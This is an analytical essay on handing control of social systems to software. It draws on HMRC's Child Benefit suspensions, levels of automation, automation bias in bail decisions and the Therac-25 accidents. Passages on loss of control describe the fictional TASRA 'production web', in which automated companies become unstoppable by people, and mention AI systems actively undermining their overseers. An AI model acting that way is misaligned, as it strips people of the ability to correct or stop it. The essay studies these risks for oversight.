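# Machine control of social systems: does it bring risks beyond weaker human accountability?

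## What is being handed to machines, and how to tell the risks apart

Software now does much of the coordinating work that officials, traders, engineers and managers used to do. It picks out benefit claims for investigation, places orders on stock exchanges, balances electricity networks and ranks what people see online. Plans for such systems date back to at least 1962, when Alexander Kharkevich, the director of a Soviet research institute, proposed a computer network for controlling the national economy. From 1971 to 1973 the Chilean government worked on its own system, Project Cybersyn. A common worry about such handovers is that nobody can hold a machine to account as they would a person, but this may not cover everything that can go wrong. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to approve a handover, because appointing a person to answer for a system guards against some failures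 and not others.

Of the three situations that follow, only the first has happened. Between August and October 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, opened 23,794 enquiries into people who were claiming Child Benefit, a payment to families, but appeared from travel records to have left the country. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC suspended each payment as soon as it opened the enquiry and asked the claimant for proof of residence. The travel records came mainly from details that passengers give before they travel, so they included people who never boarded. They also marked as absent people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the Irish land border. A pilot in 2024 had screened out some of these errors by checking payroll records for a UK job.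 For the full rollout HMRC moved that check to the end of the process, because it had to use temporary staff who lacked the experience to do it. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that about 14,400 of the 23,700 people whose cases had closed by late July were eligible after all, including 744 of the 826 in Northern Ireland.

The complaint that nobody was accountable fits this case well. HMRC had not appointed a Senior Responsible Owner, the official with overall responsibility for a government project. Operations, analysis and policy staff had agreed at a workshop to move the payroll check, and more senior officials had not scrutinised closely enough how that would affect eligible families.

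A power grid might use a program to open and close breakers to keep supply and demand in balance. In a hypothetical attack, an intruder steals an engineer's login and feeds the program false readings, causing it to cut off power to a city. A director at the grid company approved the program and understands it. She will lose her job over the blackout and may go to prison.

The remaining situation, also fictional, comes from *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the society-wide harms that AI could cause. Companies buy software to advise their managers, then let the software replace the managers. Firms that still rely on people lose business to faster and cheaper rivals. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight begin trading with one another and eventually form a "production web" that needs no outside input. Auditors find few records that a person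 can read, and uneasy board members cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely placate them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are doing harm, no one can stop them, because their plants are too secure and people depend on them too much.

In both imagined cases, someone can still be called to account. The grid company's director answers for the blackout, but the person who caused it answers to no one. The automated companies still have boards that a court could in principle summon, but these boards can no longer change what the companies do.

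### Terms

A social system coordinates the actions of many people, as a benefits agency, a market or a power grid does. Machine control means that software selects and carries out the actions that steer such a system, whether or not a person formally approves them. Algorithmic governance is the use of software by the state or by firms to make, recommend or enforce decisions about people. The two overlap, but a program that balances a power grid is an example of machine control and not of algorithmic governance, because it makes no decisions about particular people.

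The Child Benefit case shows why the words about formal approval matter. Beyond the Vote's summary, *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025), reports that Marks assured MPs in November 2025 that HMRC takes no automated decisions to end entitlement. But families lost their money before that stage, when HMRC suspended their payments. The only checks left between the computer match and the suspension were whether the claimant had died, had already stopped receiving the benefit or was under another enquiry. None of these could show that a family still lived in the UK, so the match in effect determined whose payments stopped, regardless of who opened the enquiries.

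Accountability is used loosely to mean something close to good conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives it a stricter meaning with seven parts. There is (1) a relationship between an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum to which it must answer, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal, or sometimes the press or the public. The actor has (2) a formal or informal obligation (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct, which takes more than publishing data. The forum can (5) ask questions and (6) pass judgement, and the actor (7) may face consequences. Bovens includes the last part because the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, distinguishes giving an account from volunteering information. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include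 ombudsmen, who in many countries can obtain redress but cannot punish anyone.

All of these parts were present in the Child Benefit affair, though they came late. The National Audit Office investigated, the Public Accounts Committee opened an inquiry, and a group of MPs called the suspension of payments "cavalier" (BBC, *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*). Marks explained, apologised and promised to carry out every recommendation, and HMRC backdated the payments of people it had found eligible. The consequences were mild. By April 2026 HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

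Other harms can occur without any breakdown in this relation. A security failure is harm caused by someone without authority, inside or outside the organisation, taking over, misleading or disabling a system. An interaction accident is harm that arises, without an attacker, from automated systems reacting to each other or sharing a component that fails. Critch and Russell's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies together reduced the value of the US stock market by more than a trillion dollars within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage.

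The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" to mean that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Applied to social systems, including those that run on simpler software, the term means that people can no longer stop, correct or redirect the system, or can do so only at extreme cost. A hijacked power grid is therefore a security failure rather than a loss of control in this sense, because the intruder controls it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. It adds that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone can leave them unable to reach their goals.

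Bengio and colleagues distinguish an active form of loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. Experts disagree widely about how likely the active form is. The production web is closer to the passive form and to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture.

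### The full-accountability test

The full-accountability test helps to sort these risks by how much of each would remain if a named person had to answer for the system, knew what it did and faced real consequences if it caused harm. Usually, only part of the risk would remain.

An owner with a career at stake would probably have removed much of the risk in the Child Benefit rollout, because they would have had reason to ask what moving the payroll check would do. Some errors would have remained. In the pilot, with experienced staff and the check in place, HMRC suspended payments to every claimant under enquiry but found only 61% of them ineligible. An owner also might not have noticed that the Home Office, which did the matching, had begun to search five years of travel instead of twelve months. HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun.

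Full accountability changes less in the case of the grid. A director who fears prosecution will spend more on defence, and break-ins will succeed less often, but the intruder is as skilled and as willing as before. In the case of the production web, full accountability becomes harder to assume, because it depends on somebody being able to impose real consequences.

A serious objection to sorting risks in this way is that every risk is ultimately one of accountability. On this view, people who faced the full consequences of a dangerous system would never deploy it. The break-in, the market crash and the runaway economy each depend on somebody's decision to switch the system on, made in the expectation that others would bear some of the consequences. Bovens gives the objection some support. He calls accountability retrospective by nature, since actors explain themselves after the fact, but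 he also stresses that it works through anticipation, because officials who expect a bad verdict change course beforehand. Critch and Russell organise their entire scheme around accountability. Their decision tree begins with whether any unified group is accountable for creating the technology, then turns to what its creators expected and intended. They place the production web under "diffusion of responsibility".

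The objection is right that firmer accountability would reduce many of these risks to some degree, but there are four conditions under which it cannot deal with all of them.

Sometimes someone outside the forum's reach causes the harm. A forum needs an actor who is obliged to appear before it, and a foreign criminal or a hostile state is not. The forum can and should turn to the operator instead, but a better-equipped intruder can still defeat an operator that has every incentive to keep intruders out. Critch and Russell's tree also classifies this case poorly. Most of its branches depend on the intentions of the people who created the AI, and the makers of the grid program meant well, so the tree groups a deliberate attack with systems that turned out harmful by mistake.

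Accountability works partly by giving people a reason to anticipate harm, so it also fails where nobody could have foreseen or prevented the harm. Every company in the flash crash could have had an accountable head of trading who knew her own program thoroughly, and the way the programs interacted might still have surprised them all. A law could make somebody pay for the damage anyway, but companies would then be warier of automated trading in general without knowing which change would prevent the next crash.

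The third condition is that nobody can undo the harm by the time anyone answers for it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* takes much the same view as Bovens, that forums may monitor actors as they act but accountability basically comes afterwards. HMRC could send the missing money, though late and after much distress, but nobody can make similar amends to people who die in a long blackout. On its own, this is the weakest of the four conditions, since a person who clearly foresaw an irreversible disaster and expected punishment would hold back. It matters when people misjudge the odds, or when the harm far exceeds any penalty a forum can impose. A director can lose at most her post, her savings and her freedom over a disaster that may kill thousands.

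Last, the forum itself may have lost power. A forum can question, judge and impose consequences only if it is strong enough to insist on them, and in the production web no body that strong is left. This can also happen without machines. Critch and Russell compare the production web to the oil and tobacco industries, which people built and then found very difficult to regulate because companies interfered with the regulators. Even when someone in such an industry is responsible for a harm, the weakened forum can do little to hold them to account.

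A defender of the objection could reply that *full* accountability includes perfect foresight, unlimited penalties and a forum that nobody can weaken. But that makes the claim true by definition, so it no longer helps anyone choose a safeguard. Bovens complained that the concept of accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and this definition would broaden it further to include network defences, spare generators and off switches.

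### What "distinct" can mean, and where to start

A risk can be distinct from weak accountability in three senses. It can have a different cause, and several published schemes sort risks by cause. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of existing classifications, records whose actions led to a risk, whether they were intentional and at what stage of a system's life the risk arose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse by people, misalignment (an AI system pursues goals other than those people intended) and systemic effects of many systems interacting. A risk may also be distinct because it needs a remedy that no amount of explaining, judging and punishing would replace, or because the harm is of a kind that human institutions never produced.

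A risk can be distinct in one of these senses and not in another. An intruder on the grid is a different cause from a careless official and calls for a different remedy, network defences rather than a right of appeal, but the harm is not new, because saboteurs could black out a city before any software ran the grid. Chin and colleagues hold that even the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time. The remedy matters most in a decision about handing control to machines, while novelty matters less and is harder to prove. A risk that a named owner, an audit and a right of appeal would deal with needs no separate place in the assessment, but any other risk does, even if the harm is old.

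Someone judging a proposed handover can therefore start by asking who really controls the system, because an official who approves actions she cannot stop is not a safeguard and cannot fairly be blamed. The second question is who answers for the system, and how that compares with the accountability of the people and offices it would replace. The next questions concern risks other than accountability: who could attack the system, what else would fail with it, and what people could still stop, how fast, and what they would lose by doing so. The last question is whether people are slowly losing influence. That loss may show only over years and across many handovers, each of which could have passed every earlier question.

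## Checking whether the people in charge can still intervene

To find out who controls a system in practice, an assessor needs to know what the machine decides and how fast, who can see what it is doing, who can stop it, and what would do its work if it were switched off. The assessor can't learn these things from job titles. A head of service may have the legal power to halt a program but learn of its mistakes only when newspapers report them.

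Whether the people in charge can see a problem and whether they can stop it need separate answers, because control depends on both. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which takes a continuous loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The loop can break at any point. One break they list is a lagging indicator, which shows trouble only after it has begun. Intervention can also depend on what runs after a shutdown. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can still switch off its program, but then nobody gets paid, so the person with the switch may not dare to use it.

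### Levels of automation

Engineers who study how people work with machines have a standard way of describing how much a machine decides. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, described for choosing and acting by a ten-level scale.

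| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
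| 10 | Acts without any reference to the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is the one to look for in a proposal. At level 5 the system waits for approval, so an overworked reviewer holds up the queue and managers soon hear about it. At level 6 the system proceeds unless the reviewer objects, so the queue keeps moving and nobody notices when the reviewing stops.

A system's level on paper can differ from its level in practice. Even if an HMRC official approved every suspension of Child Benefit, as level 5 requires, the system worked more like level 7, because the official had almost nothing to base a refusal on.

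Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to judge a level of automation first by how it affects the workload, situational awareness, complacency and skills of the people involved, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. But the scale describes a design better than it predicts behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, who call for research on real operating environments instead of artificial ones, agree with a fellow researcher that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. An assessor can use the levels to ask what a proposal hands over to machines, but has to find out separately what the reviewers will do.

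### Acting faster than people can object

The levels leave out time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like because people made it. He granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but understanding it may take longer than the machine needs to finish its task. Human criticism then "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". People who have the power to stop a machine may therefore use it too late.

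Wiener added that the power to stop a machine is useless unless the operator knows it needs stopping. He compared an operator without this information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because the brain receives no signals about the body's position. He thought automation makes this worse because it leaves designers and operators unaware of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

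His example of a bottle factory shows that even a slow machine can do serious damage before its owner intervenes. The owner programs the factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The bottles pile up faster than he finds out about the problem. The same delay can cause trouble in an office. Suppose an agency's software applies a faulty rule to 20,000 applications a day, and complaints take four working weeks to reach someone who can see a pattern in them. By then the agency has applied the rule 400,000 times.

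Even if Wiener is right, people can sometimes control a fast machine by testing it beforehand or by setting limits for another machine to enforce, as stock exchanges do with automatic trading halts. Both methods depend on somebody having imagined the failure in advance. Wiener's own condition was that people's understanding of the machine should develop in step with its performance, which is hard for any organisation that buys its software from somebody else to meet.

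### Skills that fade

A slower system gives people time to intervene, but this helps only if they still know how. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about operators who monitor automatic systems in chemical plants and other industrial processes and take over when those systems fail. Bainbridge describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and therefore automate as much as possible. This leaves operators with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

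Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent years only monitoring may now be inexperienced. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. They also lack a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, whereas someone who takes over in an emergency has to act on minimal information.

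People are also limited in how well they can monitor an automated system. Bainbridge reports that vigilance experiments show even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And where a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear how reliable that judgement is if managers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task.

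Bainbridge was writing about control rooms, so her argument applies to welfare offices or loan departments only by analogy. Her point about skill probably applies best. She mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Likewise, the first reviewers of an automated benefits program will be caseworkers who used to make the decisions themselves, so a trial in the first year may make human review look more effective than it will be later. HMRC did not have this initial advantage in its national rollout, for which it used temporary staff.

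Bainbridge's remedies cost money. Operators can run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Designers can make automatic systems fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down. Failures that take only seconds need a reliable automatic response. If nobody can provide one and failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process. She adds that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training. Anyone reviewing a business case that counts the operators' wages as savings should therefore check that it includes a training budget.

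### Fourteen seconds a case

The invented agency with 20,000 decisions a day promises that a person will review each one. A real review, which means opening the file, reading the evidence and forming a view, takes 15 minutes. The agency therefore needs 5,000 hours of review a day, the full working time of 625 people on eight-hour days, without allowing for breaks, leave or training. It has hired ten people, who have 80 hours a day between them, or about 14 seconds a case.

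If the ten reviewers took 15 minutes over each case, they would get through 320 a day, or 1.6% of the total. If 5% of the program's decisions were wrong, there would be 1,000 errors a day, and a random sample of 320 cases would contain about 16 of them. The review would not help the other 984 applicants. But the reviewers could still use the sample to estimate the program's error rate. If the rate doubled overnight, careful reviewers would find about 32 errors instead of 16, and a manager with the power to stop the program would have grounds to do so the same day.

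The agency might instead send its reviewers only the cases that the program marks as doubtful. They would then spend their time where the program is least certain, but the program would determine which cases they see, and they would never see the mistakes it makes with confidence. The agency would still have to choose some of the 320 cases for review at random.

### What reviewers do in practice

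Laws and guidelines rely heavily on human review. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Twenty of the documents restrict or attach conditions to decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are easy to get round, because any nominal human involvement satisfies their wording. None of the seven documents that require "meaningful" involvement defines the term precisely. Together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Reviewers can't do any of this in 14 seconds. Policy has continued to rely on review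 since then. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

Green objects that most research finds people unable to do what these policies ask of them. Many studies report automation bias, a tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise less. It leads people to fail to act when the system raises no alert, or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. People also reject correct advice. Green concludes that such policies give agencies a false sense of security and let them shift responsibility for a bad algorithm onto junior staff. He draws on many separate experiments and field studies, so his general conclusion is fairly convincing, but an agency cannot use it to predict how often its own reviewers will fail.

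*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that American bail judges did not simply follow an algorithm's recommendations. The study examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges were free to disregard it, and did so in 18% of cases. They overrode about 12% of its recommendations to release and, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, 54% of its recommendations to detain.

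To see whether the overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse merely for being more lenient. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

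The calculation is weakened by its reliance on how detained defendants would have behaved after release, which nobody can observe. Angelova and colleagues estimate this from the results of more lenient judges, which is possible because cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Without that step, on the most extreme assumptions about detained defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The estimates held up under several alternative methods and definitions of misconduct. They measure only one aim, though it is the one the law sets for bail judges in that city. There is no comparable single measure for a caseworker who has to weigh hardship, fairness and the wording of a statute.

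The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for similar defendants, so an agency cannot show that its review works by counting overrides. The judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

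Other evidence suggests that advice can change a decision without adding information. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?*, an article from the same bank, that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even where the underlying predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to the recommendation afterwards. If so, some of the deference that looks like inattention is a sensible response to how blame is assigned.

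Review has also worked outside the courts. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff decide which reports to investigate with the help of a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Green cites an evaluation in which these staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, but also a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. The Allegheny staff and the best bail judges show that a person and a program together can do better than the program alone, but an agency will not necessarily get this result by giving somebody a veto. Excessive deference and harmful overriding both happen because the reviewer cannot tell which of the program's answers are wrong. More authority does not solve that problem, but relevant information from outside the program might, if the reviewer has time to look at it.

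An agency could test its reviewers by slipping cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch. Bainbridge advises against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting it, so the planted cases should be few. Even a few would be better evidence than the approval rate, which may be high because the program is good or because reviewers approve its decisions without reading the cases.

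### Blame without control, control without blame

When a review fails, the reviewer is on record as responsible. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes it as problematic to turn active controllers into passive monitors, especially where society still holds them responsible for the outcome. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, called the result a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the organisation and its technology.

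The ten reviewers in the invented agency are in this position. Each has signed off about 2,000 decisions a day, and when one of those decisions ruins somebody, an inquiry will find the signature. Holding the reviewers more firmly accountable achieves little, because they cannot read a file in 14 seconds. They can approve more applications if they expect punishment for wrongful refusals, or refuse more if they expect it for wrongful payments, but the threat gives them no way to make fewer mistakes.

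Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, takes up Elish's idea and adds that an official who wrongly overrides the machine bears full responsibility, while one who follows it into error can point to its reliability. Niu applies the idea of a crumple zone to *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which an American court sanctioned a lawyer for filing a brief with precedents that ChatGPT had made up. This is a weak example, because the lawyer had access to legal databases and could have checked the citations, though it would have been tedious. Blaming someone who could not have intervened is unfair, but the concept stops being useful if it also excuses people who could have intervened and did not bother.

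*The Chancellor Trap* draws its main comparison from imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of prime minister to keep all executive power for himself. No one person could answer all the memorials, the written reports and requests from the provinces, so a Grand Secretariat grew up, and its members attached a slip with a proposed reply to each one. Only the emperor could approve the draft or write another, in red ink. Approving it took a stroke of the brush, while rejecting it meant working through the matter again and writing a new reply. The dynasty's official history, as Niu quotes it, records that the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed. He kept the right to decide, but much of the power to govern passed to the secretaries. Niu expects the same to happen when officials sign what a language model has drafted, especially because its prose is fluent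 even where its facts are wrong.

The comparison makes the mechanism easy to understand, but an emperor may have approved nearly everything because his secretaries knew his mind and proposed only what he would have chosen anyway. In that case, he was controlling them quite effectively. The record of approvals looks the same either way, so one would have to know what happened when an emperor wanted something his secretaries opposed. The equivalent check on a modern agency is whether anyone there can still produce a decision without the draft.

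Niu also analyses data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. In years after a country's online public services had become more developed, a public database was less likely to record any AI incident there. Niu reads this as consistent with administrations absorbing failures before the public hears of them, but accepts that these administrations may simply be safer. The evidence is thin, because the main estimate misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the version that reaches it covers only six countries. The data also don't directly measure whether officials had stopped exercising judgement.

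The secretaries had control without a matching duty to answer for it, the opposite of the crumple zone. In a modern agency, this kind of control belongs to whoever sets the threshold for a fraud alert, chooses which documents the reviewer sees or writes the default reply. The HMRC staff who moved the payroll check had it too, and their decision affected which families lost money more than anything a caseworker did later.

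A person can therefore have either accountability or control without the other, and the full-accountability test gives a false result if an assessor applies it to the wrong person. Naming a reviewer who cannot intervene does not reduce the risk. The person to name is someone with the authority to change the program, the staffing or the time allowed for each case. In the invented agency, this is the manager who decided that ten reviewers were enough, and a forum can ask her to justify that number before the system goes live.

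## Are machines less accountable than the people they replace?

A forum can question the manager who hired too few reviewers, but not her software. People who oppose handing decisions to machines often quote a page said to come from a 1979 IBM training course. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable", and therefore must never make a management decision. Nobody has confirmed that the page is genuine. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a Twitter user who posted it in February 2017 and later said it came from internal IBM training. The user reported losing the original in a flood in 2019, and an IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding a copy. The page may still be real, since branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive.

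The premise that machines are not accountable is right if accountability means what Bovens takes it to mean, because a program has no obligation to appear before a court and nothing to lose if the court rules against it. But the conclusion that replacing people with machines weakens accountability also depends on nobody else answering for what the machine does. A bank that calculates interest by computer still answers to its regulator for the interest it charges. Anyone judging a handover therefore has to compare the old office with the new combination of software and people, and either may leave nobody accountable.

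### The Therac-25 accidents

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability by creating four barriers to it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian state-owned company. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, which gave six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single dose is about 200 rads. The first victim, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, probably received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. Two men treated in Tyler, Texas, died from their overdoses.

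The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and the X-ray setting needed a beam current about 100 times stronger. In Tyler the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e". The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the program checked for changes to the prescription only during the first part of that time, so it missed the operator's quick correction. The screen then showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a reading that suggested too low a dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did when the machine paused. At another clinic a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

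AECL repeatedly denied that the machine could be at fault. When the physicist in Marietta asked whether the beam could have reached the patient without being spread out, AECL's engineers told him it could not. In February 1986 AECL wrote to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that its machine could not have caused a patient's burns and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. But AECL had investigated an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer. After the first accident in Tyler, an AECL engineer reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. Three weeks later there was a second overdose in Tyler. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will.

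### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The first barrier is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that no one person is clearly to blame for what it does. Nissenbaum relies on Joel Feinberg's view that to be blameworthy, a person must both cause a harm and be at fault. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains, software tends to split these conditions between people. The operator in Tyler pressed the key that released the beam, but a programmer had written the faulty code over several years, starting from routines for an earlier machine whose initial software came from a French company. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 also contained code from the Therac-20. The programmer left in 1986, and when lawyers asked AECL's employees about his training and experience, none of them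 could provide any information.

Accountability can fail when many people share in a decision, even without software. Reinhart's *The many-hands and many-causes problems* describes this as a central ethical problem for companies and organisations generally. The officials who moved HMRC's payroll check did so together at a workshop, and singling one of them out would have been just as hard if they had been redesigning a paper form. Software makes the problem worse in one respect, because the people who write it may work for different companies and never meet.

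People also excuse errors as "bugs", which Nissenbaum saw as a barrier to accountability because the word makes a programmer's mistake sound like a natural hazard. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out any remaining programming errors because, AECL reasoned, testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure. Separate protective circuits could have kept the bug from injuring anyone. The Therac-20 had the same fault, but its circuits stopped the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the fault just blew fuses whenever a new class of students started making unusual typing errors. AECL had decided to rely on software for that protection in the Therac-25. Even if no programmer could have avoided every bug, a forum could have asked who made that decision and why.

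The third barrier is blaming the computer. The machine is often the most immediate cause of a harm, and it does work for which a person used to be responsible, so people who have blamed it tend to stop looking for anyone else. The Therac-25 case only partly fits, since AECL insisted for months that its computer was not at fault. But AECL did stop looking for the cause too early in Hamilton. It suspected a faulty switch, redesigned the switch and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, while admitting in its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. When Canada's radiation regulator then asked for an independent device to check the turntable's position, AECL did not fit one.

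The last barrier Nissenbaum describes is ownership without liability, in which software companies claim strong rights over their products but disclaim responsibility for the damage those products do. AECL claimed proprietary rights over its software's design. The woman injured in Marietta sued and later settled out of court, and another lawsuit ended in a settlement before lawyers could question the programmer. A settlement can compensate a victim without producing any public explanation, which is one reason Nissenbaum advises keeping accountability separate from the duty to pay.

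The four barriers explain much of the delay, but they don't show that radiographers working without computers would have been more accountable. A careless radiographer can also deny everything, and a hospital can settle that case too. The computer made accountability harder in one way and easier in another. Every clinic had the same fault, but each hospital saw only its own injured patient and heard from AECL that there were no others. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report such injuries, so the FDA depended on AECL to notice the pattern. But Hager could repeat the accident on an empty table until he understood it, which nobody can do with a tired radiographer's lapse of attention.

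### What machine learning changed

The Therac-25 followed instructions that a person had written, but many newer systems derive their behaviour from data. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, re-examines the four barriers for these newer systems.

Cooper and colleagues find that more people are involved than before. One group decides what the model should predict and which data to use, another trains and compares versions, and a third monitors the chosen version once it is in use. They often start with a general-purpose model that another company has trained on its own data. If a lender adapts such a model and it turns out to be biased, the bias may come from the original data, from the lender's adaptation or from using the model for something its maker never intended. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing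 such a harm as a solvable technical problem.

The excuse about bugs is harder to dismiss for a statistical system, because some of its errors are unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects cancer from images with 94% accuracy. It would make about 600 mistakes in 10,000 images, and its developers could call every one of them expected. If accuracy dropped, they could call the drop a bug. They could also switch between the two excuses, calling an error expected when someone says it is a bug, and a bug when someone asks why the error rate is acceptable. People decided to release a program that would make so many mistakes, and they can explain that decision, but neither excuse addresses it.

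Companies can also use mathematics as a scapegoat. When journalists reported racial bias in a tool that Northpointe sold to American courts for predicting reoffending, the company replied that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and pointed to one on which its tool showed no bias. The definitions do conflict, but someone still had to choose which one the tool would satisfy. Cooper and colleagues object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it directs attention away from the people who make such choices. They also describe companies that cite trade secrecy to refuse outside audits, and manufacturers that blame the user, as has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

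Cooper and colleagues argue from concepts and examples, so they cannot say how often these barriers stop someone from answering for a harm. In one encouraging example, computer scientists could have dismissed discrimination by their models as an inevitable result of biased data, but many treated it as a defect that developers should fix. What counts as an unavoidable error therefore depends partly on what people will tolerate.

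### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's barriers hide people who are in fact to blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, a German researcher, made the stronger claim that sometimes there is nobody to find. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes machines that go on learning while they work. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose to act differently.
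2. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour in response to surroundings that its maker cannot predict.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator therefore has enough control over some of the things it does.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
5. There will therefore be more and more harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

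One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can prove that the lift's waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but not that it will never strand anyone while it learns. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the manufacturer cannot prevent them all without stopping the learning.

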